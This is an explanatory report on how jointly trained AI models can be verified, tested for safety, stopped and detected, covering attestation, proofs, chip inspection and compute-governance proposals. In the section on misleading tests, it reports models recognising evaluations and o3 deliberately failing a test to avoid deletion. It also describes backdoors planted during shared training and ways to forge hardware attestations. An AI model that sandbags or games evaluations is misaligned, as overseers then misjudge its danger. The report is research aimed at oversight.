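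The proposal still has 13 open problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say has never been done. They presumably mean in floating point, because Kaizen has done it with integers for 10 million parameters.

Training across several data centres is another unsolved problem, and an open run would make it harder. The design relies on an auditor's device that records the traffic between the trainer's machines, so that the trainer cannot invent a whole computation. The device can't record traffic between processors inside one machine. For a Covenant-72B participant with a single eight-processor machine, it could therefore record only one message per round, which summarised 30 steps and was already public.

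Errors in the proof software are a separate risk. Xia and colleagues worked with a refactored version of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's output. They found that its proofs still passed after someone had changed the model's weights, because the program did not connect the weights to the claim it was supposed to prove.

### How attestation works

Even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter a trusted execution environment. For Nvidia's H100 processor, Edgeless Systems, a company that sells software for such hardware, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the following chain:

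1. During production, Nvidia burns a unique private key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware (its built-in software) that carries Nvidia's signature. It also computes a hash of this firmware, called a measurement.
3. A remote verifier sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report with the measurement and the number, which prevents anyone from presenting an old report.
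4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the measurement with reference values published by Nvidia.

According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a GPU's attestation result includes the driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements match the expected values. None of this identifies the training program, which the computer's main processor loads. That processor must therefore provide a trusted execution environment too, using technology from Intel or AMD. It runs the software in a confidential virtual machine, which is sealed off from the rest of the computer, and signs a measurement of what it has loaded. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the statements from the GPU and the main processor together.

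If the measured software includes the training program, the program can hash its data, starting weights and results and add these hashes to the signed statement. The verifier also needs the program's source code and a way to reproduce the program's hash. Otherwise, the statement shows only that the machine ran an unknown program. Like an exact replay, this check doesn't rule out errors in the program or poisoned data.

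### Which machines support it

The H100 was Nvidia's first processor with this feature. Nvidia says that earlier generations checked and encrypted their firmware but had no built-in way to attest what they had loaded. The newer B200 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition also support attestation, although a confidential virtual machine can use only one RTX PRO 6000, according to Nvidia's release notes.

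These are all data-centre or server products, and ordinary consumer cards lack the feature. Requiring attestation would therefore have excluded most of the 330 contributed nodes in Avraham and colleagues' run, whose software check at admission could not rely on a key in the graphics card. Covenant-72B's participants needed at least eight B200s or similar processors, so its organisers could have required attestation without changing the hardware much, though they would also have had to require suitable main processors.

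The protection slows down data transfer between the two kinds of processor. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, one method encrypts the data, places it in ordinary shared memory and decrypts it on the other side. A newer method encrypts the connection directly, so the data doesn't have to pass through that shared memory, but both processors and any switch between them have to support it. The slowdown should be smaller when a processor computes for a long time on data it already holds, as it does between exchanges in DiLoCo.

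One alternative is to train on ordinary hardware and use protected hardware only for checks. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate results during training, then repeats randomly chosen parts in a trusted execution environment. Training took 11 to 36 per cent longer. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the system stored 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 training examples. This approach could suit an open run with consumer cards, because only the verifier would need protected hardware. But participants would have to upload the stored results for the chosen parts, which could take hours on a home connection.

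### Work that crosses several machines

An attestation covers one machine, which may contain several graphics processors. Intel's service can check several H100s or B200s together, so a Covenant-72B participant could present one attestation for all eight of its processors. The attestation doesn't cover data that arrives from another machine, so the receiving program has to check who sent it and whether the sender was running the agreed program.

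Authenticating messages between attested machines takes little work under data parallelism with long rounds, where each participant sends one message about every 20 minutes. Under pipeline parallelism, every batch passes through several machines in both directions. Each machine would have to sign its activations and gradients, or send them over a channel set up after checking the other machine's attestation. A single unprotected machine in the middle could still corrupt everything that passed through it.

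### When the untrusted participant owns the machine

Researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated the protections of attested hardware. In a commercial data centre, guards, locked rooms and staff who could lose their jobs limit this risk, and customers mainly want protection from other customers and from the operator's software. In an open training run, the machine's owner may be the attacker, and can open the case, work on it undisturbed for months and buy a second machine to practise on.

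An attacker who obtained the signing key could sign false statements about any program or data, even without doing any training. The verifier would receive a valid signature and certificate. The verifier might notice if the same key appeared in many places at once, but a careful attacker would use the key for only one participant.

Nvidia partly addresses physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encrypting the connection between processors is meant to protect it against them. They also mention restricted entry and vetted technicians as ways to secure machines in a data centre. An anonymous participant can't assure the organisers that such measures are in place.

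*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that regulators should require hardware to be tamper-evident, like the seals used in nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proof. This standard is reasonable for a registered data centre that an inspector can visit, but in a permissionless run, nobody may know where the machine is. Attestation is therefore better suited to a group of hospitals that know one another, have signed contracts and can let an inspector examine their machines.

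Participants also have to trust the manufacturers. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the protected area now extends from the main processor to the graphics processor, so a flaw in either could undermine the result. Nvidia issues the certificates, and its attestation services provide the reference values and report whether a certificate is still valid. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see this dependence on a few companies as a serious weakness for international agreements. They expect that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

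Attestation has one advantage over proofs of computation. Every chip has its own key, so if organisers accepted each key only once, someone with 20 identities would need 20 chips. This would make Sybil attacks more expensive and the assumption of an honest majority more realistic, though a wealthy attacker could still buy or rent the chips.

### Joining the statements of 20 participants

Suppose 20 participants train a model with SparseLoCo, and each has a protected machine. At the end of round t, the program on participant r's machine signs

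A_r = Sign_r(t, H(code), H(θ(t−1)), H(D_r), H(e_r(t−1)), H(s_r(t)), H(e_r(t)))

H is a hash function, θ(t−1) is the shared weights at the start of the round, D_r is the participant's data and s_r is its update. The remaining two hashes commit the participant to the contents of its buffer of unsent changes, e_r, before and after the round. Without them, a participant could insert a malicious change into the buffer between rounds, and the program would send it as if it came from earlier training.

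The aggregator, which combines the updates, checks that

- each signature belongs to a different, valid chip
- all participants used the agreed program and started from the same weights
- each participant used its assigned data
- each buffer is the one with which the participant ended the previous round
- each update matches its hash

It then adds up the updates, applies the result to the shared weights and signs

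B(t) = Sign_agg(t, H(code_agg), H(θ(t−1)), H(A_1, …, A_20), H(θ(t)))

The next round has to start from the weights with the hash H(θ(t)), which links the rounds together. The aggregator records departures and late updates, as it would in a log for replays. A verifier can follow the chain from the initial weights to the finished model. Over 1,000 rounds, it would have to check up to 21,000 signatures, which an ordinary computer can check quickly.

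If all updates are public, as in Covenant-72B, anyone can repeat the addition, so the aggregator does not need protected hardware. Hospitals that want to keep their updates secret need an aggregator that runs on protected hardware, and the verifier would receive only the hashes and signatures.

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the signatures in this scheme. Each participant would prove that its update follows from the committed weights, data and buffer, and the aggregator would combine the 20 proofs recursively into one. Nobody would have to trust a chip, but every participant would face the proving times described above. It would be more practical to keep the signed statements and use a recursive proof only to show that all the signatures are valid. Checking signatures takes very little computing compared with training, and the verifier would receive one short proof instead of 21,000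 signatures.

The signatures are only as reliable as the least secure machine. If each machine independently has a 1 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance that at least one of 20 is compromised is 18 per cent. For 70 participants, the minimum number of identifiers in Covenant-72B, it is about 50 per cent. One compromised participant could train on poisoned documents and sign a statement naming the agreed data, and every signature in the chain would still be valid.

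The organisers should therefore continue limiting the size of updates and replaying randomly chosen steps. A replay can expose a false statement even if its signature is valid, because rerunning the step on the agreed data will not reproduce the update.

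## Showing that a jointly trained model met safety requirements

A complete chain of valid signatures can show how participants trained a model, but not how the finished model behaves. In the earlier example, universities and volunteers promised that their medical model would refuse to explain how to make nerve agents. No known method can prove that a large language model will refuse every such request, however the user words it. An auditor therefore has to replace the claim "this model is safe" with narrower claims that evidence can prove or disprove.

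| Claim | Evidence that would be enough | Who could sign it |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers applied the agreed filters to the training data | Hashes of the text before and after filtering, and a rerun of the filter | The organisation that prepared the data, and an auditor who reran the filter |
| The agreed safety training took place | Hashes of the training examples and of the weights before and after, and a replay | The team that did the training, and an auditor who replayed it |
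| These exact weights got these results on a named test | A repeat of the test, a statement from attested hardware, or a zero-knowledge proof | An independent tester, or the chip that ran the test |
| The released weights are the tested ones | Two matching hashes | Nobody has to, because anyone with the file can compare them |

A filter usually judges each document separately, so an auditor can check it on a sample. If the auditor reruns it on 3,000 random documents and every decision matches the original, the filter very probably went wrong on fewer than 0.1 per cent of documents. In a dataset as large as Covenant-72B's, 0.1 per cent could still be several hundred thousand documents. Simple filters need so little computation that an auditor could rerun them on every document. When hospitals keep their data private, the filter has to run on the hospitals' premises, preferably on attested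 hardware.

The claim about filters covers only the declared data, and proving that nobody added other text is much harder. Correct filtering can also leave dangerous material in, such as the toxicology textbooks in the medical dataset. Similarly, a replay of the safety training shows that the team carried it out, but somebody has to test the model to show that the training worked.

### Testing committed weights

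Before the test, the developer publishes a hash of the weights. The auditor chooses the questions only afterwards, because a developer who knew them could train the model to answer exactly those questions well. The tester then signs

S = Sign(H(weights), H(test program), H(questions), H(settings), result)

Anyone who later receives the weights can hash them and look for a matching statement.

The settings belong in the statement because they can change the result. When the Covenant team compared chat models, it tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models without their usual conversation format, which clashed with the way the tests present worked examples. It tested K2-Chat with its own format. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in a conversation may well answer the same requests in plain text.

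A dishonest developer could also run a test many times and publish only the best result. Testers can prevent this by registering each test in a public log before it starts. They should also report how many requests they tested, because a model that gives no harmful answers to 500 requests might still answer up to about 0.6 per cent of similar requests harmfully.

When the weights are public, anyone can download them and repeat the test, so there is little need for special hardware or proofs. These are useful when the developer wants to keep the weights secret, or the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train on them.

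### Audits in protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a way to test a model when both the weights and the questions are secret. The developer and the auditor first check a signed measurement of the program running in a trusted execution environment. They then encrypt their files so that only this program can read them. The program runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with anything outside it. It outputs only the overall result and publishes a signed statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

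The same method can cover the model's later use. A protected machine loads the weights, checks that their hash matches the audited model's, and signs each answer. A user who never sees the weights can then confirm that an answer came from the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are protected environments without a graphics processor. They tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. To save memory, they quantised the model, reducing each weight to four bits. The graphics processor used for comparison ran the model at 16 bits.

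| | Protected CPU, 4 bits | Ordinary CPU, 4 bits | Graphics processor, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The protected test cost about 48 times as much per token as the test on the graphics processor. *Attestable Audits* gives a figure of 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the ordinary CPU. At these speeds, a larger test with 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take a month and cost $290 in the enclave, compared with seven hours and $6 on the graphics processor. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times.

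A bigger problem for a safety claim is that the prototype tested a compressed copy of the model. The protected hardware can sign a statement that it made the copy from the original weights, and Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's results as a valid approximation of the original's. The two versions gave toxic answers at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring, but their accuracy differed, which shows that they can behave differently. The auditor should therefore test the original if that is the version the developer releases.

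The auditor and the developer also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which in the prototype is Amazon. They could repeat the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each verifier can rely on the one it trusts. But every extra machine receives the secret weights and questions, so a flaw in any machine could leak both.

### Proving test results

A zero-knowledge proof can replace trust in the hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes how to convert a model into equations and prove, for each test question, that weights with a certain hash produced the answer. A verifier checks the proofs and calculates the score. The model's owner can instead prove only the overall score and keep the individual answers secret.

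The method worked well for very small models. A digit classifier with 3,600 parameters needed 0.3 seconds per proof. But for a language model with 250,000 parameters, proving each generated token took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB file for the prover, although verification took less than three seconds. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, proving a single token from Covenant-72B would take about 26 years.

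Newer proof systems are much faster. Xia and colleagues proved a fine-tuning step with a 13-billion-parameter model in 327 seconds, and proving the same step for a model of Covenant-72B's size would take about 30 minutes. That step covered 2,048 tokens and included a backward pass, which a test doesn't need. Because the prover can process all of an answer's tokens together once the model has generated it, proving 1,000 answers of up to 2,048 tokens might take one A100 processor about three weeks. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that proofs could become practical for safety tests long before they are practical for whole training runs.

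Unlike multiple-choice tests, safety tests require deciding whether each answer is harmful, and testers often use another language model as the judge. A proof of the overall score would then also have to cover the judge's computation. South and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with programming tests, where the proof would have to include running the code that the model wrote.

They also suggest a way to check a model after release without proving every answer. The provider responds immediately, and users can later challenge it to prove that a particular answer came from the tested weights. Challenging even a small random share of the answers would make it risky for a provider to switch models.

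### What Covenant-72B's organisers could show

Participants in an open training run pre-trained Covenant-72B, but the team alone fine-tuned it into a chat model. The team did this offline on about 14.8 billion tokens, first with texts of up to 4,096 tokens and then up to 8,192. The examples came from open collections of conversations and instructions, along with material on coding, mathematics, science and tasks for AI agents.

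*Covenant-72B* compares the chat model with others on 13 benchmarks of abilities such as general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. None tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. The chat model scored 64.7 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions precisely, compared with 40.7 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. Following instructions well makes a model more useful as an assistant, but could also make it more helpful to someone with a harmful purpose.

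Outsiders can fill this gap because the team published the weights under an open licence. An auditor could download the chat model, publish its hash and run any safety test on it. If the questions have to stay secret, the test could run on protected hardware. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 145 GB, which is more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100, but attestation services can now check several processors together.

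The fine-tuning would be much easier to verify than the pre-training because it was short and one team controlled it. To repeat it, an auditor would need the examples, their order, the settings and the starting weights. A single server running at the speed of one participant's server in the open run could repeat all of it in about 17 days. Replaying a random sample of the steps would take far less time.

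The organisers could also publish hashes of the pre-training data they hosted and use the public updates to show how the shared weights changed, but they could not show that every anonymous participant trained only on that data.

Any safety test should use the final weights, since even a short last stage of training can change a model noticeably. The final 14.2 billion tokens of pre-training, only 1.3 per cent of the total, raised the model's MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1 per cent. Safety results could change just as much between an earlier checkpoint and the final weights.

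### When a passed test is misleading

A valid statement shows that a test took place and what the result was. South and colleagues write that such a statement is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A test can miss a backdoor, for example, unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

Capable models can also recognise that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank article, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found that frontier models can reliably distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers still can't guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, and that incidents, including one in AISI's own testing, have shown this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor,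 Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

Recognising a test matters because a model may then change its behaviour. IAPS also describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. A model that did the same in a test of dangerous knowledge would look safer than it is, and a proof of its result would still be valid.

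More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and also examined whether they could tell the simulation from real use. Apollo Research (2026) expects models' recognition of tests to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at hiding it. This is probably a smaller concern for Covenant-72B, whose abilities are close to those of a model from 2023, than for a shared run near the frontier.

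A statement also stops applying once somebody changes the weights. Anyone may fine-tune Covenant-72B and publish the result under another name. The new file will have a different hash, so a user who checks it can tell that the old results don't cover the new model. Someone who uses the model through a website can't check the hash and would need signed answers or the right to challenge them.

Shared fine-tuning would make this problem worse, because untrusted participants could affect the safety training itself. Ersoy and colleagues planted a backdoor from a single pipeline stage, and it often survived later safety training. In federated fine-tuning, each participant trains a complete copy of the model, or a set of added weights, on private data. An attacker could include examples of harmful requests with helpful answers in that data, and the organisers could not inspect them. The organisers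 would have to repeat the safety tests after the last shared update, and would preferably do the final safety training themselves.

A central developer faces most of these limits too. Its tests can miss backdoors, its models can recognise tests, and its customers may fine-tune whatever it releases. But it knows who worked on the model, can restrict who changes the data, and can investigate if something goes wrong. In an open run, the people who could have planted a backdoor may be anonymous, so the organisers must rely more on tests that are bad at finding backdoors.

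A company that trains a model alone can keep it private if it fails a test, but under data parallelism every participant already has a complete copy. This openness does help with testing, because outside researchers can study the weights and internal activations directly instead of relying only on the model's answers.

### When nobody holds the whole model

The company Pluralis wants to prevent participants from obtaining the whole model, so that the network can charge for access and share the income with the people who trained it. Under pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only a few layers, but one could leave and rejoin until it had collected every layer. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes making layers obtained at different times incompatible.

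Suppose one stage ends with a matrix of weights V and the next begins with a matrix U. At regular intervals, the two stages agree on a random invertible matrix T and change their weights:

V ← VT

U ← T⁻¹U

The model as a whole behaves as before because T and T⁻¹ cancel out. For example, suppose V and U are single numbers instead of matrices, with V = 6 and U = 0.5. Together they multiply the input by 3. If T = 2, they become 12 and 0.25, which still multiply it by 3. Combining the old V with the new U would multiply it by 1.5 instead. The stages then delete T so that nobody can look it up later.

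In tests on models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes barely affected the quality of the predictions. An attacker who combined layers from different times got a model about as bad as one with random weights. Repairing it took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train a new one. Long and colleagues ran these experiments on single machines, not on a real network.

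They acknowledge that the design also stops safety researchers from inspecting the weights, and that it could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. Outsiders can still send the model questions and read its answers, but they can't examine its activations for signs of a backdoor or signs that it recognizes when it is being tested. This is a serious loss if the answers alone are unreliable evidence.

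Linking a test to particular weights is also difficult. Each stage could publish a hash of its own weights, and the organisers could combine these into one commitment. But Long and colleagues consider changing the weights every 30 seconds while the model is in use, and every change produces new hashes. A user couldn't tell whether a new hash came from a harmless transformation or from tampering. Attested hardware could solve this by signing a statement that the only change was multiplication by T in one stage and by its inverse in the next, but every machine in the network would need such hardware.

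The design also assumes that no participant has a machine in every stage at once. An inspector who did could copy all the layers and test the complete model in the usual way. If a network with seven equally large stages assigned machines at random, someone with 50 machines would have more than a 99 per cent chance of covering all seven. An attacker could also copy the model this way, so the network might limit each participant to one stage.

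Pluralis could have tested the complete Pluralis-8B model using the checkpoints it saved from every stage. A public dashboard showed accuracy on standard benchmarks during the run, but tests in the middle of such a run are hard to interpret because machines in the same stage don't have identical weights. According to Avraham and colleagues, the machines averaged only 5 per cent of their weights every 20 steps, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. With the 60 or so contributed machines spread evenly over the middle stages, a test question could have taken about 134 million routes through the network, each with slightly different weights. A safety test should therefore use a saved checkpoint with one fixed set of weights per stage.

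### Who can stop a run

A test during training is useful only if somebody can act on the result. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. For example, if a checkpoint halfway through a shared run gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the organisers may want to stop the run.

If a checkpoint proved dangerous in a run like Covenant-72B, the validator could stop selecting updates and the organisers could stop the payments. Participants who trained for money would probably leave. But they would still have the checkpoint, and a few of them could continue training it on their own. The Covenant team also published intermediate checkpoints, which would let people who never took part do the same.

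Pluralis could have stopped its run more effectively by switching off its own machines, which included every machine in the first and last stages. Each contributor would have been left with a few middle layers. In tests before the run, operators could also shut down chosen machines by writing a signal to the directory that the machines use to find one another. The software already makes a machine leave the run after certain errors, such as invalid numbers in its gradients. The developers could also make it leave after a signed report of a failed safety test, although the machine's owner could alter the software to ignore the report.

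This control depends on the central role that Pluralis eventually wants to give up. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network might leave no one able to stop training or shut down a finished model. They consider published weights easier to control, because running a large model for many users still requires specialised processors, usually in data centres that a government can find. A network that trained and ran models on scattered machines could remove that means of control too. They say developers of decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

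Participants could agree on a stopping rule before training begins, but a good one would be hard to choose. If any single participant can stop the run, so can a saboteur. If stopping requires a majority, one owner with many identities can block it. A pipeline also stops when every machine in one stage leaves, but the network will try to replace them, and payments will attract new participants.

Long and colleagues suggest that a diverse group of participants should jointly monitor the model and enforce rules on its use. But in their design, participants earn money only while people use the model, which gives them a reason to vote against shutting it down.

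## Finding large training runs that are spread over many sites

An authority can test a model or stop a run only if it knows that the run exists. Finding the largest runs used to be fairly easy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why regulators became interested in computing hardware. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power, usually in one big data centre, so they are hard to hide. Governments can restrict access to chips much more easily than access to data, algorithms or finished models. Computing power is also easy to measure, and a few companies dominate the main steps of chip production. Rules that rely on these facts are called compute governance.

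In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues estimated that the largest runs need well over 100 megawatts, about as much power as 80,000 households use. Satellites and electricity companies can detect a site of that size, but not what it is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation. Software that also analyses network and processor activity has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. It is less accurate when a run is split among several cloud providers.

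A run spread over several sites isn't necessarily hard to see. One design for a run by a single company links 23 data centres with 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable and draws 10 gigawatts, or more than 400 megawatts per site. By contrast, Covenant-72B would have used about 0.3 megawatts in total, spread over many places, if each of 20 participants ran one server with eight modern AI processors, which draws roughly 15 kilowatts.

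### Shavit's scheme for inspecting chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors could find a forbidden training run even if its owner had good lawyers and skilled hackers. The scheme covers specialised data-centre chips and has five steps:

1. Governments monitor the factories and keep a directory of who owns each chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips.
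2. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. The owner stores this snapshot, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce the snapshot and a training transcript that explains how training led to those weights.
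5. The inspectors check the transcript on a small cluster that both sides trust, and then check whether the run followed the rules.

The snapshot is useful because a chip's share of the weights contains millions or billions of numbers, and an owner is very unlikely to get the same numbers from a different computation. Researchers don't yet know whether an owner could still invent a convincing transcript, a problem closely related to the weaknesses of proof-of-learning. If the owner refuses to supply a transcript, the inspectors treat the refusal as a sign of guilt.

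Inspectors don't have to visit every chip, because a large run uses many and they need to find only one. For a run that lasts as long as one inspection period, the number of chips to inspect is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

where p is the desired chance of catching the run, q the share of the owner's chips that took part, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day and T the length of the period in days. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a 30-day run. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the chips in the run will have at least one. Inspecting 24 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of finding a snapshot from the run.

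Shavit also estimated how much work it would take to monitor the whole world. With 10 million chips, over five times the stock in 2022, catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector handled 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The guarantee of detection applies only to runs at least twice as large as the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit does not show a violation. It also does not cover older chips that lack the necessary security features.

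### What fails when the chips have many owners

The scheme still works if one company divides a run among several data centres, provided that it uses specialised chips in all of them. Several owners acting together are harder to catch. Suppose 100 companies each own 10,000 chips and contribute ten of them to a joint run. By the formula above, an inspector who audits only one company has to check about 2,400 of its chips for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run.

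Shavit suggests treating all owners as one. In this example, inspectors would still check about 2,400 chips, but only 24 at each company. However, they would need access to every owner, and doing this worldwide is likely to be practical only for the very largest runs.

The transcript is a more serious problem. Suppose inspectors find a snapshot on the server of a participant in a run like Covenant-72B. By replaying the participant's own round, they may confirm that its steps produced the snapshot. But the participant can't account for the shared weights at the start of the round, because they depend on everyone else's data and private buffers. Some of those people are anonymous, and others may have left months ago.

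The inspectors would then know that the chip had helped train a large model, but not whether the run as a whole had broken a rule. In Covenant-72B, the participants' updates were public, so inspectors could count the rounds and estimate total compute. A private group might leave no such record. Treating a missing transcript as a sign of guilt would be unfair to a participant who never had one.

Some of Shavit's other precautions don't fit open runs either. An owner might present one long run as many short ones, so the scheme requires every run to start from random weights generated from a known seed. But an honest newcomer to an open run starts from weights that others have already trained. Another precaution is to commit to the data and settings before training begins, but nobody knows then who will take part. A joint log, in which each participant's record refers back to the previous shared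 weights, could solve both problems, but inspectors would need authority over whoever keeps it.

The scheme leaves out consumer hardware. Shavit considers it unacceptable to monitor people's personal computers, and in 2023 such machines were poorly suited to large runs. Three years later, most of the outside machines in Pluralis-8B were consumer graphics cards. If large runs on such cards become practical, Shavit suggests looking for data centres or regulating fast network switches. Neither measure would help much with machines in private homes that communicate over ordinary internet connections.

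### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines several methods so that one can catch what another misses. It gives inspectors four things to check: that owners describe their declared computing truthfully, that this computing follows the rules, that declared data centres do no other large-scale work, and that nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Inspectors need to do all four checks well, because a cheater will exploit whichever one they do worst.

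Each of the six layers could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record and sign what they do | Existing features are probably not secure enough, and replacing chips would be expensive |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The most thorough versions require new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with the declared work | Small undeclared jobs disappear in the margin of error |
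| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence work | States gather evidence themselves | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

The first three layers are still being developed, while the others could start soon. Nearly 300 people are listed as contributors to GPT-4 and over 1,200 to Google's Gemini, so a secret project of that kind would have many potential whistleblowers.

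Baker and colleagues designed the system for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. The chips may be in different places, but the researchers count them as a cluster only if one entity controls them all. A permissionless run doesn't fit this definition, and it would also be hard to detect with sensors. If a participant used eight processors in a data centre with 10,000, the run would account for 0.08 per cent of the site's chips.

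Baker and colleagues expect decentralised training to make sites harder to find from satellite images. Tracking chips from the factory onwards and whistleblower programmes could still work when the sites are fairly small. If thousands of consumer devices were enough for a dangerous run, the three technical layers would fail because they monitor only AI chips. They think the other three layers could still work, since such a network would need many accomplices. This is a good argument about secret networks, but it doesn't apply to public runs, because their contributors have no secret to reveal.

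### MIRI's analysis

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until it is safe. Its 2025 proposal would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Modelling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that developers could carry out runs above current compute thresholds using sites that each fall below the proposed registration limits, at a cost that rises steeply with scale.

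The main uncertainty is in the model's efficiency estimates, which come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of an AI model training in parallel. Rahman extrapolates from these to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B later did better than the model assumed in several respects, but it averaged only 17 contributors per round, so it hardly tested the effect of adding copies. That effect causes the largest loss of efficiency in most of the modelled runs, so the result depends heavily on the part of the model with the least evidence.

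Rahman nevertheless considers the general conclusion robust, but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. The analysis also assumes that an offender has enough good text to avoid repeating any and is willing to train for up to two years. A shorter run would still cross the thresholds, but a long one gives inspectors and whistleblowers more time. The extra cost currently makes this kind of evasion unattractive, but it could become more tempting if governments restricted ordinary training.

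### Which countermeasures could work

Rahman rates six countermeasures, assuming that governments manage to introduce them.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
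| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman advises against bandwidth limits and traffic monitoring. Limits strict enough to hinder distributed training would slow everyone's internet connection, and there are too many customers to audit. Monitoring would reveal little, because most traffic is encrypted and newer training methods send so little data.

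A registry records who owns each chip from production to disposal, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Spreading a run over many sites makes it less efficient, so an offender needs more chips than a normal developer and has more trouble finding enough unregistered ones. The main gap is chips already in use. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes to locate most of them when the agreement takes effect.

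Many people rent chips instead of buying them, so a registry of owners needs support from cloud companies, which already record who uses which chips and for how long. But Kryś and colleagues say the companies would have to share information to notice a customer who splits a run among several providers, and that work on such arrangements is progressing too slowly.

**Location checks.** As in attestation, a trusted server sends a chip a random number and receives a signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Software-based location checks could be ready fairly soon.

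The proposed US Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips to prevent smuggling to China. In November 2026, it was being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The chip industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not comment.

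In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March doesn't require location signals. The government could choose "periodic" audits instead, and these wouldn't have to be unannounced. The requirement also applies to chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would reveal nothing about a run inside the United States.

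Even perfect location checks show only where a chip is. If 20 registered owners in 20 cities train a model together, all their chips will be in the expected places. Location checks are much better at finding missing chips than chips that work together.

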